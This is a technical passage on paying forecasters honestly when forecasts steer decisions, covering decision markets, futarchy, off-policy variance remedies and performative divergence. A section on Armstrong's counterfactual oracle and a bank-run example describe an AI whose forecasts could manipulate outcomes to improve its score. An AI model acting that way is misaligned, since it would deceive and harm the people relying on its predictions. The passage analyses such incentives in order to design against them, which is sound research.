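The principal computes this minimum for every action once the final forecasts are in. If the minima add up to more than 1, no decision rule fits the budget. Otherwise, the principal gives any leftover probability to the preferred action.

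Suppose there are two actions, both forecasts open at 0.5, and they close at 0.9 and 0.6. The budget is 2, and the principal uses the Brier score. Before weighting, the largest payment is 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24 for the first action and 0.09 for the second, each made if the action succeeds. Dividing these payments by the budget gives minimum probabilities of 0.12 and 0.045. The remaining 0.835 goes to the first action, which raises its probability to 0.955. If the draw picks the second action and it succeeds, the principal pays 0.09/0.045 = 2, the whole budget. If the draw picks the first action and it succeeds, the principal pays about 0.25.

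If the forecasts are right, the principal succeeds with probability 0.955 × 0.9 + 0.045 × 0.6 = 0.8865, which is 0.0135 less than the 0.9 it would get by always taking the better action. A budget of 20 would reduce this loss to 0.00135. The expected payment is 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.17 under either budget, so the larger budget's only drawback is that the principal must keep more money in reserve. A principal who doubles every payment to attract better forecasters also doubles the minima, unless the budget doubles too.

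Under this rule, the minimum probability of taking an action can rise when the experts show that the action is bad. If the second forecast falls from 0.5 to 0.02, the principal owes 0.2496 before weighting when that action fails, and the minimum rises to about 0.125. The principal then has to choose an action that will almost certainly fail in one out of every eight decisions, and the overall chance of success drops to 0.79. To avoid this, the principal can open the market with a low forecast for actions that already look bad. If the second forecast opens at 0.05 and falls to 0.02, the minimum is only about 0.001.

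As written, the formula also gives zero probability to any non-preferred action whose final forecast equals its initial one. The rule then lacks full support, and the proof of honesty no longer applies. Setting a small minimum probability for every action fixes this without raising the worst-case loss, because the principal owes little or nothing on a forecast that has hardly changed.

### Whether forecasters believe in the draw

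In the budget example, the draw picks the weaker action 45 times in 1,000. When it does, the principal already has the forecasts and could raise the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9 by ignoring the draw. The project manager faces the same temptation whenever the draw picks the worse developer. Chen and colleagues (2014) add that with more than two actions, the draw may pick the one the principal likes least.

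A manager who always ignores the draw gives experts a reason to lie, but ignoring it occasionally may do no harm. In the hiring example with the nine-in-ten rule, the expert wants to raise A's forecast from 60% to 70% and agrees with the market's 80% for B. If the expert expects the manager to overrule half of the draws that favor the lower forecast, an honest report is worth only 0.005, because A gets the job half as often as the weights assume. Reporting about 73% for both developers, with A just ahead, is worth about 0.007. By the same calculation, lying is worth more than honesty when the manager overrules more than about 36% of these draws.

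The principal could let an outside party conduct the draw, but would still have to carry out the result. A promise to follow the draw is easier to believe when the principal makes many small decisions, such as which version of a web page to show each visitor, than when it makes a large decision rarely, such as choosing a company's chief executive once a decade. With many small decisions, each bad draw does little harm, and forecasters can check whether the frequencies match the announced probabilities.

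### Who carries the risk

In the schemes described so far, forecasters settle with the principal after the outcome, and some may owe a lot. Most prediction markets avoid this by selling *securities*, shares that pay a fixed sum if a certain event happens. Buyers pay at the time of purchase, so they cannot lose more than they paid. Chen and colleagues expected a securities version of their market to need either variable payouts or large upfront costs, and considered both undesirable.

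*Securities Based Decision Markets* develops such a version, with variable payouts. The principal sells one kind of share for each pair of an action and an outcome, at prices that serve as the market's forecasts. If the principal takes action $a$, a share in that action and the outcome that occurs pays $1/\pi(a)$. All other shares pay nothing, and traders get no refund for shares in actions the principal did not take. For example, if the principal has a 0.05 probability of taking an action, a share in its success pays 20 if the principal takes it and it succeeds. If the action would succeed with probability 0.6, the share is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 20 = 0.6 on average, which is the correct forecast.

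Traders have the same expected profit as under the weighted score, but the risks are distributed differently. In the paper's numerical example, the market uses the logarithmic score and all forecasts open at 0.5. A trader buys two shares in one outcome of the first action, which moves its forecast to 0.88, and one share in an outcome of the second action, which moves its forecast to 0.73. The shares cost about 2.05 in total. If the second action is chosen with probability 0.05, the worst cases are as follows.

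| Design | Most the trader can lose | Most the principal can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | 12.4 | 7.6 |
| Shares without refunds | 2.05 | 17.9 |

The trader's maximum loss no longer depends on the action probabilities, so a principal can make bad actions rare without deterring traders with the risk of large debts. But a trader who buys shares only in the second action loses the whole stake at least 19 times in 20. Under the weighted score, the same trader would usually neither gain nor lose.

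When traders hold shares, the principal cannot know its worst-case loss in advance, even if it sets a minimum for the action probabilities. Under the weighted score, the amount it may owe depends only on the opening and final forecasts. With shares, it also depends on how many shares the traders hold, and they can buy more without changing the forecasts. For example, a trader can buy 1,000 shares in every outcome of the second action for 1,000 without changing any prices. The principal takes that action one time in twenty, and then owes the trader 20,000. The trader's average profit is zero, but the payout can ruin a principal that has budgeted only for losses set by the forecasts.

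In one remedy from the paper, traders make all their forecasts by *short selling*, which means they sell shares to the principal and promise to pay whatever the shares turn out to be worth. The principal then pays at the start, and its worst-case loss is the sum of each action's largest unweighted payment. With the Brier score and the forecasts from the budget example, this would be 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, however small the action probabilities. The traders now carry the large debts and must prove they can pay them. The principal can also pass the risk to an outside insurer, who would take the other side of the lottery, though probably for a fee.

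### Whether the market can do without random decisions

Robin Hanson calls government by decision markets *futarchy*. In 2025, bloggers debated whether his original design, which uses refunds instead of weights, can give good advice when the principal never decides at random.

Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argues that the price of a conditional bet cannot isolate a decision's effect, because it reflects everything the decision reveals, including things the decision does not cause. Suppose traders think Tesla would do slightly better under a new chief executive, but have heard a rumor that the chair of the board wants to ruin Elon Musk, the current chief executive. If the chair fires him, the rumor is probably true, and she may go on to damage the company to destroy his wealth. Traders therefore forecast a low share price if she fires him, even though firing him would raise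 the price.

Letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem, as Dynomight shows with two coins. The market will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 for heads, and refund bets on the other coin. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B lands the same way every time, with a 59% chance that it's heads and a 41% chance that it's tails. A trader who expects others to find out which way B lands should pay more for B than for A. If B lands heads, its price will rise, the market will flip it, and the trader will win. If it lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get the money back.

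Dynomight also proves that no other payout formula helps as long as the market refunds bets when the price is too low. Two traders who disagree only about what would happen in the refunded cases expect the same payments, so they make the same bids. Chen and colleagues used nearly the same argument in 2011 to show that full support is necessary. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* adds the objection that the organization is harmed by bad policies while traders profit from betting on how well off it will be.

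In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the coin prices are wrong but argues that the bias arises when someone decides using information that arrived after traders set the price. He recommends announcing the decision shortly before making it, and letting people who know what the decision maker knows trade in the market. Bolton Bailey had meanwhile set up a real market on the coins. Traders priced B far above A until the truth about B came out a day before the close, but the closing prices were right.

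Dynomight replied with a version in which nobody knows when the market will end. Each day, there is one chance in 30 that the market closes and one in 30 that the truth about B comes out. Half the time, therefore, the market closes first. If traders expect it to flip B in that case, a bet on B is worth

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.59+0.5\times 0.59}{0.5+0.5\times 0.59}\approx 0.74.$$

The numerator is the chance that the market flips B and B lands heads, and the denominator is the chance that the market flips B. B's price stays above A's 60 cents until the last moment, so a market that closes before the truth is revealed picks the worse coin. Hanson proposes holding a separate market just before every possible decision, with waiting as a third option, so that no information can arrive between the price and the decision.

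Another commenter, So8res, objected that the prices of losing options may be too high, but doubted that the wrong option could win. A trader can safely overpay for an option only while someone else has to push it into first place. The trader who pushes it there should believe in the option, because that bet may stand. This argument is convincing for the last bid before a decision. It fails in the version with a random closing date, where a trader who pushes B past A at 61 cents still makes a profit on average, because the truth may come out before the market closes.

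Hanson's remedies do not affect the incentive to steer the decision. In the hiring example, the last expert still gains by understating B's chances without weights, even though no information arrives after the expert's report and everyone knows when the manager will decide.

Both sides agree that random decisions would remove the bias, but disagree about whether randomizing is worth doing. Occasional random decisions do not remove the bias without weights. Suppose the type of coin B will be revealed before the market closes, and the principal then flips the coin with the higher price 19 times in 20 and the other coin one time in 20. With refunds and no weights, an early bet on B is worth about 96 cents. If the principal divides each trader's profit or loss by the probability of choosing the coin that was flipped, the fair price is 59 cents. The weights work even though other traders know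 more, because once the final prices are fixed, the random choice of which coin to flip does not depend on B's type.

Hanson's least harmful proposal, in *Decision Selection Bias*, is to randomly reject about 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise have adopted. Failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. But the market would still never adopt a change with a poor forecast, so the rule lacks full support and traders can safely give false forecasts for such changes. Hanson says that estimates of what happens after a change might remain biased. One of his readers asked whether the bets would need to be conditional on the decision having been random. They would, because otherwise the rejected changes would include those that the market rejected because of their forecasts.

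### Scoring only the cases decided at random

Hanson had suggested this in a 2006 article. The decision maker rolls two dice and, if both show a one, flips a coin to choose the policy. Traders bet on what will happen if the dice show two ones and the coin picks a given policy. The market voids a bet if those conditions aren't met.

A principal can pay a forecaster in the same way. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of cases that the principal decides at random, and $\rho(a)$ the chance of action $a$ in such a case. The principal pays nothing in the other cases. A case is random and ends in action $a$ with probability $\varepsilon\rho(a)$, so dividing the score by this number gives an expected payment of

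$$\sum_a \varepsilon\rho(a)\sum_y p_a(y)\,\frac{s(f_a,y)}{\varepsilon\rho(a)} \;=\; \sum_a\sum_y p_a(y)\,s(f_a,y),$$

the same as when the principal weights every case. Honesty would be optimal even without the weights, because here the forecaster cannot influence $\varepsilon$ or $\rho(a)$. The weights keep the average payment from shrinking with $\varepsilon$ and make each action count equally. With the two dice and the coin, the weight is 72.

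The advantage is that the principal doesn't need to know the action probabilities in the cases it doesn't decide at random. A committee can debate the forecast, hear new evidence and vote, even if nobody could say how likely the result was. The forecaster must not know beforehand which cases the principal will decide at random, or it would have no reason to be honest in the rest.

Scoring only the random cases wastes most of the data. In the running example, suppose the principal uses the threshold rule, flips a coin in one case out of three, and receives an honest report. If the principal weights every case, a loss counts 1.2 times under action 0 and six times under action 1. If the principal scores only the random cases, a loss counts six times under either action, and the other two-thirds of cases get zero weight. The average loss is 0.4375 either way, but the standard deviation per case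 rises from 0.61 to 0.82 when only the random cases are scored. The principal would then need about 1.8 times as many cases to measure the average loss equally well.

All the extra scatter comes from action 0, the default. The principal discards the cases in which it chose action 0 deliberately, although it knows their probability and could have used them. Action 1 occurs only when the coin picks it, so its losses have the same weights in both designs.

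### Forecasts that nobody reads

In AI safety, an *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a *counterfactual oracle* to keep such a system from using its answers to influence the world. His design has the same structure as scoring only random cases, but the two actions are letting people read the answer and having a device erase it before anyone reads it.

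After the oracle gives its forecast, the device erases it with a fixed probability, say one in a hundred, before anyone reads it. This probability doesn't depend on the forecast. If the device erases the forecast, the principal waits for the outcome and scores the oracle by a strictly proper rule. If people read the forecast, the oracle gets no score. The oracle can therefore improve its expected score only by predicting what will happen if nobody sees the forecast.

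Erasing the answer also gives the principal forecast-invariance in every scored case, which weights cannot provide. If nothing leaks, a forecast that nobody has read cannot influence the outcome. In the Covid example where distancing cuts the chance of a large wave from 0.8 to 0.25, the oracle's best answer is 0.8, since the government does nothing unless a forecast alarms it. If the government reads this forecast and imposes distancing, the oracle loses nothing, because its forecast was about a world without the warning. In the bank example, the oracle would give the chance of a run when the newspaper prints no forecast, and could no longer gain by causing the run it predicts.

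For the same reason, the oracle's forecast does not predict what will happen after the government reads it. A forecast of 0.8 indicates that a wave is likely, but it would be the same if distancing had no effect. A principal who wants to compare actions can ask for one forecast per action and take a random action whenever the device erases the forecast. With two equally likely actions and one erasure in a hundred, each action has a weight of 200, and most of the evidence still goes unused.

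Even these forecasts only predict what each action would do if nobody had seen the forecast. If reading the forecast keeps people at home, its figure for "no distancing" will be too high whenever the government publishes the forecast. To learn how people respond to a forecast, the principal would have to score cases in which people read it, and the oracle could then improve its score by influencing them.

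## Measuring and reducing the variance of weighted scores

Weights make the average score right, but a single score can be far from the average. In the running example with the threshold rule and a coin flip in one case out of three, an honest forecaster's weighted loss averages 0.4375. The loss is 0.3 whenever the principal takes action 0. Under action 1, it is 0.375 after a failure and 3.375 after a success. Because of this noise, the principal needs more cases to tell a good forecaster from a bad one, and a risk-averse forecaster may change the report to avoid it.

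Statisticians have several ways of reducing such noise, but most are meant for estimation, where a small bias is often worth accepting for much less variance. When a score determines a payment, even a small bias can be harmful, because the forecaster may be able to influence the bias.

### The variance of one weighted score

Let $S$ be the ordinary score. With probability $\pi(a)$, the principal takes action $a$ and the weighted score is $S/\pi(a)$. The variance is the average square minus the squared average:

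$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Var} \;&=\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[S^2\mid a]}{\pi(a)^2} \;-\; \Bigl(\sum_a \mathbb{E}[S\mid a]\Bigr)^2\\
&=\; \sum_a \frac{\mathbb{E}[S^2\mid a]}{\pi(a)} \;-\; \Bigl(\sum_a \mathbb{E}[S\mid a]\Bigr)^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

The action probability cancels in the average but not in the average square, because squaring the score also squares the weight.

After an honest report in the running example, the Brier loss under action 0 is always 0.25, so its square is 0.0625. The average squared loss under action 1 is about 0.082. If actions 0 and 1 have probabilities 5/6 and 1/6, the variance of the weighted loss is 0.075 + 0.492 − 0.191, or about 0.376. Its standard deviation is therefore 0.61, compared with only 0.09 for the ordinary loss. If action 1 had a probability of 0.01, the weighted loss would have a standard deviation of 2.8. At 0.0001 it would be about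 ten times that, since the standard deviation grows with the square root of the largest weight.

A principal who cared only about measuring the forecaster would make each action's probability proportional to the square root of its average squared loss. Here, action 1 would get a probability of 53%, and the standard deviation would fall to 0.31. But the chance of success would fall from 0.46 to 0.37.

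### How many cases the principal needs

In a simulation, Boeken and colleagues compare the honest report of 0.5 and 0.25 with a bad forecast of 0.7 and 0.45. Both lead to the same action probabilities under the threshold rule, so the bad forecast's errors do not affect the choice of action. The bad forecast is off by 0.2 for each action, which raises the expected weighted loss by 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

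Suppose that two forecasters make these reports and the principal scores each on separate cases. The variance per case is 0.376 for the good forecast and 0.203 for the bad one. For the gap of 0.08 to equal two standard errors, each forecaster needs

$$n \;=\; \frac{4\,(0.376+0.203)}{0.08^2} \;\approx\; 362$$

cases. With the ordinary score the gap is only 0.04, but the noise is so much smaller that about 106 cases would do. At 46 cases, the largest sample in the simulation, the good forecaster gets the lower average weighted loss only about three times in four. (This figure assumes that the principal knows the action probabilities, whereas the simulation estimated them from the data.)

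The principal needs far fewer cases if it scores both forecasts on the same outcomes. Much of the noise then affects both losses alike and cancels in the difference, so about 146 cases are enough. If action 1 had a probability of 0.01, the principal would need about 2,000 shared cases or 8,300 separate ones for each forecaster.

### Remedies designed for estimation

Inverse probability weights go back to a 1952 paper on survey sampling by Horvitz and Thompson. Researchers in machine learning use them for *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating how one decision rule would perform from data gathered under another. A search company might use it to estimate how many clicks a new way of choosing advertisements would get before trying it on users. Large weights make these estimates vary widely too, and most remedies come from this field.

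A remedy used as a payment must reduce the variance and keep honest reporting optimal. The table applies several remedies to the running example. Its last two columns compare the honest report with a report of 0.4 for both actions, which steers the principal toward action 1.

| Loss charged to the forecaster | Standard deviation, honest report | Expected loss, honest report | Expected loss, 0.4 and 0.4 |
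|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.09 | 0.240 | 0.218 |
| Weighted | 0.61 | 0.438 | 0.470 |
| Weights capped at 2 | 0.18 | 0.313 | 0.297 |
| Weighted, corrected by a predicted loss of 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.438 | 0.470 |
| Weighted, corrected by the loss the report implies | 0.53 | 0.438 | 0.470 |
| Weighted, with action 1 multiplied by 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.288 | 0.302 |

### Capping the weights

The simplest remedy is to replace every weight above some cap $c$ with $c$. In the example, a cap of 2 lowers the standard deviation from 0.61 to 0.18, but a false report can again have a lower expected loss than an honest one. If an action's probability is below $1/c$, its loss is now multiplied by $c\,\pi(a\mid f)$ in the expected loss instead of by 1, so the expected loss again depends on a probability that the forecaster can influence. After an honest report, the loss for action 1 is multiplied by a third,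 so the expected loss is 0.25 + 0.1875/3 = 0.3125. After a report of 0.4 for both actions, the loss for action 0 is multiplied by a third, and the expected loss is 0.26/3 + 0.21, or about 0.297.

With this threshold rule, the lie raises the forecaster's expected score for any cap below about 3.3. If the thresholds were close enough to the true probabilities, it would do so for any cap below 6, the largest weight in the example. A cap is harmless only if it never applies, which the principal can ensure by giving every action a probability of at least $1/c$. This lowers the variance without rewarding dishonest forecasts, but it makes the principal's decisions worse.

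In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study of Bing's advertising system, Léon Bottou and colleagues use a harsher version that sets weights above the limit to zero, and they bound the resulting bias. They set the limit at the fifth-largest weight in the data. They tested the method on 22 million search result pages for which the system had randomly varied the minimum score an advertisement needed for a prominent place. Their estimates of the effect of lowering this minimum by 18% closely matched the results of a separate experiment that lowered it.

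Zeroing large weights is worse than capping them when the scores determine a forecaster's pay. If the principal ignores the action with the weight of 6, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.25, while reporting 0.4 for both actions has an expected loss of only 0.21. These losses are the same as under the threshold rule without randomization. The bound on the bias guarantees only that the expected Brier loss for the ignored action lies between 0 and 1, and more data of the same kind cannot narrow that range.

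*Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) derives an explicit formula for the clipping threshold that best balances bias against variance. This makes a better estimator, but the expected payment still depends on the action probability whenever a weight is clipped.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Another common estimator divides the sum of the weighted losses by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. If a sample happens to include too many cases with large weights, the denominator grows along with the numerator, so the estimate varies less. With a single case, however, the weights cancel and leave the ordinary score, which still has the faults that weighting was meant to correct.

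More cases help only gradually. Suppose the forecaster makes one report for several cases, and the principal draws an action separately in each. Under the threshold rule with the coin, reporting 0.4 for both actions still has a lower expected loss than honesty with two, three or four cases, though with four the difference is only 0.0003. With five or more cases, honesty has the lower expected loss. But the rare action always counts for less than its full share on average, so for any number of cases, some lie has a lower expected loss than honesty if the threshold is close enough to the truth.

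The rare action loses part of its share because it sometimes does not occur. With ten cases, there is about a one-in-six chance that the principal never takes action 1, and then the score depends on action 0 alone. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* rejects this estimator for the same reason, since it gives wrong answers when the data barely cover some of the possibilities.

A related normalization has made trained forecasters poorly calibrated in experiments. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a method for training language models to reason, has the model answer the same question several times. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) used GRPO to train models to forecast yes-or-no events, with the logarithmic score as the reward.

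In a synthetic test with 20 categories of questions, each with its own true probability, models trained with the division by the standard deviation ended up forecasting the lowest or highest probability available, 0.01 or 0.99. The average gap between forecast and frequency was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. For a language model with four billion parameters trained to predict the results of gene experiments, the gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

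The forecasts in these experiments could not affect the outcomes, so the models could not have improved their scores by influencing them. The overconfidence came from GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's scores. When most of a group's forecasts are above one half, their scores vary more if the event doesn't happen than if it does. GRPO therefore divides the penalty for overconfidence by a larger number than the reward for it, which pushes the forecasts further up. Subtracting the group's average did not have this effect.

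### Subtracting what the principal can predict

Subtraction also keeps honesty optimal for weighted scores. The decision markets of Chen and colleagues already use it. They pay each expert only for the improvement over the previous forecast, which reduces the variance. In the running example, the standard deviation of the honest forecaster's payment is 0.61 without subtraction. It falls to 0.55 if the previous forecast was 0.5 for both actions, and to 0.12 if the previous forecasts were 0.45 and 0.3.

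The expected payment shrinks even faster, from 0.0625 in the first case to 0.005 in the second, so the standard deviation rises from about 9 times the expected payment to about 24 times. The standard deviation falls roughly in proportion to the distance between the old and new forecasts, while the expected payment falls with the square of that distance. An expert who makes a small correction therefore takes a large risk relative to the expected payment.

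A principal who wants to know the forecaster's total loss can subtract a prediction of the loss and add it back in a form that needs no weight. Let $q_b$ be the predicted loss under action $b$. If the principal takes action $a$ and the forecaster's loss is $L$, the corrected loss is

$$\sum_b q_b \;+\; \frac{L-q_a}{\pi(a)}.$$

On average, the subtracted term $q_a/\pi(a)$ equals $\sum_b q_b$, so the predictions cancel and leave the expected weighted loss. This holds for any predictions that the principal fixes before drawing the action. If the predictions are accurate, the weights multiply only the small differences $L-q_a$.

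Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, brought this estimator from statistics to off-policy evaluation. *Doubly robust* means that the estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the action probabilities are right. They show that its bias is the average product of the prediction error and the relative error in the probabilities. On nine public datasets, they kept one randomly chosen result per example, hid the rest, and estimated a classifier's error rate from the results they kept. The weighted and doubly robust estimates were both unbiased, and the doubly robust ones were closer to the true error rate. Estimates from the predictions alone had a much larger bias.

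A principal who draws the action at random knows each action's probability, so honest forecasting stays optimal however poor the predictions $q_b$ are. If the action probabilities used in the weights are wrong, honesty is still optimal when each $q_b$ equals the entropy, which is the expected loss of a correct forecast. The expected corrected loss is then the total entropy plus a nonnegative multiple of each squared forecast error. But a principal who knew the entropy of a yes-or-no event could already narrow its probability to two values that sum to one.

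The forecaster's own report can supply the predictions. A forecaster who reports $f_b$ implies an expected loss of $f_b(1-f_b)$. Using this as $q_b$ may look like an invitation to cheat, but the predictions cancel on average even if they depend on the report. For the Brier loss, the corrected loss becomes

$$\sum_b f_b(1-f_b) \;+\; \frac{(1-2f_a)(y-f_a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

The weight now multiplies only the forecast error $y-f_a$, which averages zero if the forecast is right. In the running example, an honest forecaster's loss is exactly 0.4375 whenever the principal takes action 0. The overall standard deviation of the loss falls to 0.53. This payment is one of the strictly proper payments that Chen and colleagues described, with a particular choice of slopes.

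However, it depends more on the principal keeping to the announced probabilities. Suppose the principal overrules half of the draws that pick the action the rule disfavors. The forecaster's best report for action 1 is then 0 instead of 0.25. The unweighted part of the loss rewards claims of certainty, and the weighted part, which is meant to punish false certainty, applies half as often as it should.

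Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, study the case where the prediction is a single number $\beta$ for all actions. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) had placed plain weights, division by the sum of the weights and doubly robust estimates in one framework of such corrections, with a formula for the best $\beta$. If $w$ is the weight, this is

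$$\beta^* \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,\,wL)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)}.$$

Jeunen and Gupta prove that in large samples, dividing by the sum of the weights has the same variance as setting $\beta$ to the true average loss. The best $\beta$ is usually a different value, which gives a lower variance. In the running example, setting $\beta$ to the average loss per action, 0.219, gives a standard deviation of 0.537 per case, while the best $\beta$, 0.172, gives 0.530. The gain is small here, but it can be large when the data come from a very different decision rule than the one under study. Jeunen and Gupta still consider dividing by the sum of the weights a convenient default for very small samples, but that advice applies to estimation, not to payments.

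The best $\beta$ depends on the true probabilities, so the principal has to estimate it. Estimating $\beta$ from the same cases it is meant to correct reintroduces a bias that is inversely proportional to the number of cases. Jeunen and Gupta remove this bias by estimating $\beta$ on one part of the data and applying it to the rest. Similarly, a principal who pays forecasters can estimate $\beta$ from earlier cases.

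Some newer estimators give up exact unbiasedness. *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) proposes a nonparametric weighting method that models and reduces the bias of predicted rewards but is not designed to be doubly robust. A principal could use such a method to study past forecasts, but before using it to pay forecasters, the principal would first have to show that the forecasters cannot influence any remaining bias.

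### The noise that remains

Even perfect predictions leave the standard deviation at 0.53 in the running example. The variance of a weighted loss has two parts. One comes from differences between the actions' average weighted losses, and good predictions remove it. The other comes from the randomness of the outcome once the action is fixed, and it equals

$$\sum_a \frac{\mathrm{Var}(L\mid a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

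A prediction made before the outcome is known cannot change this part of the variance. Dudík and colleagues find the same term in the variance of the plain weighted estimate and of the doubly robust one. Under action 0, an honest forecaster's loss is always 0.25, so its variance is zero. Under action 1, the loss has a variance of 0.0469, and dividing by 1/6 gives 0.281, three-quarters of the original variance of 0.376. With only two actions of unequal probability, a single well-chosen $\beta$ is enough to remove the other quarter.

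Subtracting another forecast's score can reduce the variance of a payment below this floor, as in the market, because that score also depends on the outcome. But this does not make it easier to tell two forecasters apart on the same cases, because the subtracted score cancels when we take the difference between their scores. That difference has its own outcome noise, which the principal still has to divide by the action probability. For the good and bad forecasts above, this noise accounts for nearly all the variance, so perfect predictions would reduce the number of shared cases needed only from 146 to 143. To do much better, the principal has to take the rare action more often or collect more cases.

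### Caring less about some actions

The principal can also lower the variance by scaling down the weighted scores. If the principal multiplies the weighted score for each action $a$ by a positive constant $c_a$ announced in advance, the expected payment becomes $\sum_a c_a\,\mathbb{E}[S\mid a]$, and an honest report is still the only optimal one.

If $c_0=1$ and $c_1=0.2$, an honest report in the running example leads to a multiplier of 1.2 for both actions. The forecaster's loss is then 1.2 times the ordinary loss, with a standard deviation of 0.11. After a dishonest report of 0.4 for both actions, the multiplier is 6 for action 0 and 0.24 for action 1. The expected loss rises from 0.2875 to 0.302, so the forecaster does better by reporting honestly, even though an honest forecaster never receives a weight above 1.2.

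The drawback is a weaker incentive to forecast action 1 accurately. The penalty for an error of 0.15 in its forecast falls from 0.0225 to 0.0045, so a forecaster may not make the effort needed to learn about action 1. The constants must also not depend on the forecaster's report. A cap fails because it makes them depend on the report. The principal therefore has to decide beforehand which actions matter less, without using the new forecast to find out which ones will be rare.

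### Forecasters who dislike risk

So far, variance has only cost the principal information. For a risk-averse forecaster, it also changes the best report.

Suppose the forecaster has constant risk aversion $r$, which means that they minimize the average of $e^{r\times\text{loss}}$. If an action has probability $\pi$ and a true chance of success $p$, the part of this average that depends on the forecast $f$ is proportional to

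$$p\,e^{r(1-f)^2/\pi} + (1-p)\,e^{rf^2/\pi}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero and taking logarithms gives the best report:

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} \;+\; \frac{r}{\pi}\,(2f-1) \;=\; \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $r=0$, the solution is $f=p$. Otherwise the second term pulls the report toward 0.5, the only forecast whose Brier loss is the same for both outcomes. Since $r$ appears only as $r/\pi$, a weight of $1/\pi=6$ has the same effect as making the forecaster six times as risk-averse.

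A forecaster with $r=1$ would give up a little over 0.4 units of score to avoid a coin flip that wins or loses one unit. Under the ordinary score, this forecaster reports 0.32 for action 1, whose true chance of success is 0.25. Under the weighted score, the report is 0.43 if the action has a one in six chance of being taken, and 0.495 if it has a one in a hundred chance, so the forecast for a rare action contains almost no information. A principal who knew $r$ exactly could work back from 0.495 to 0.25, but a report of 0.497 would correspond to a chance of about 0.35.

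In a market, the pull is toward the current forecast instead of 0.5, as with the risk-averse expert in the hiring example.

Forecasters also have a motive to steer the decision again, because the weights remove the action probabilities from the average payment but not from its variance. In the running example, the standard deviation of an honest forecaster's payment is 0.61 if action 1 has a one in six chance of being chosen and 0.31 if both actions are equally likely. If the decision rule randomizes more when the forecasts are close together, a forecaster can reduce this risk by making the actions look more alike than they are.

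Smaller payments reduce both distortions. If the payments were a hundredth as large, the same forecaster would report 0.256 instead of 0.43 for action 1, but would also have a hundredth of the incentive to work on the forecast.

The principal can instead pay with a chance to win a fixed prize. If every action has a probability of at least $\pi_{\min}$, the principal can set the chance of winning to $1-\pi_{\min}L/\pi(a)$, which lies between 0 and 1. Since the only possible results are winning and not winning, anyone who maximizes expected utility and wants the prize will maximize the chance of winning it, however much they dislike risk. The average chance of winning is $1-\pi_{\min}\mathbb{E}[L/\pi(a)]$, so maximizing it minimizes the expected weighted loss, and honesty is optimal again.

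Rare actions now weaken the forecaster's incentive to report truthfully. If the least likely action has probability 1/6, reporting 0.4 for both actions instead of the truth lowers the chance of winning by about half a percentage point. If it has probability 0.01, the same misreport would lower the chance by only about 0.03 percentage points, and the principal would need to offer a very large prize to make the forecaster care.

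## Scoring with an unbiased estimate of the forecast's error

Weights prevent steering by removing the action probabilities from the expected score. Boeken and colleagues propose a second remedy that leaves those probabilities in place. Steering improves the forecaster's score only because some actions have less entropy than others. If the principal subtracts the entropy and penalizes the forecaster only for the divergence, a low-entropy action is worth no more to the forecaster than a high-entropy one.

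The principal cannot compute the entropy directly because it depends on the probabilities the principal is asking about. But the principal can estimate the divergence without bias after observing several outcomes of the same forecast.

### Charging only for the divergence

The *performative divergence* is the divergence between a forecast and the outcome distribution that this forecast brings about, averaged over the actions it leads to. In the notation of the earlier sections, with $s$ for the scoring rule, it is

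$$D(f)\;=\;\sum_a \pi(a\mid f)\,\sum_y p_a(y)\,\bigl[\,s(p_a,y)-s(f_a,y)\,\bigr].$$

For the Brier loss, this reduces to $\sum_a \pi(a\mid f)\,(p_a-f_a)^2$. The table splits the running example's expected Brier losses into their two parts.

| Decision rule | Forecasts for actions 0 and 1 | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher forecast wins | 0.5 and 0.25 (correct) | 0.250 | 0 |
| Higher forecast wins | 0.2 and 0.25 | 0.188 | 0 |
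| Threshold rule | 0.5 and 0.25 (correct) | 0.250 | 0 |
| Threshold rule | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.188 | 0.023 |
| Threshold rule, one choice in three random | 0.5 and 0.25 (correct) | 0.240 | 0 |
| Threshold rule, one choice in three random | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.198 | 0.020 |

The lies in the table all lower the entropy without lowering the divergence. In general, no lie can lower the divergence if $s$ is proper. For each action, the inner sum is the expected score of the truth minus the expected score of the forecast, which cannot be negative when $s$ is proper. The action probabilities cannot be negative either, so $D(f)\ge 0$. A forecast that is right about every action with positive probability makes every term zero, so it achieves this minimum. If $s$ is strictly proper, a forecast that is wrong about any such action has a positive divergence.

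The forecaster can still influence the action probabilities but gains nothing by doing so. An honest report makes every term zero, so how the probabilities are distributed among the terms doesn't matter.

The argument doesn't assume forecast-invariance, which the weighted score needs. The probabilities $p_a$ may depend on $f$, as long as some forecast is right about the actions it leads to. In the bank example, where the Brier score favored predicting a certain run, a forecast of 100% has a divergence of about 0.003, while the three correct forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% have none. The newspaper's AI therefore has no reason to exaggerate, but it also has no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, although a run is much more likely after the second forecast. In the first Covid example, no forecast is correct, and a forecast of 50% has the lowest divergence, 0.25.

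### Estimating the divergence from pairs of cases

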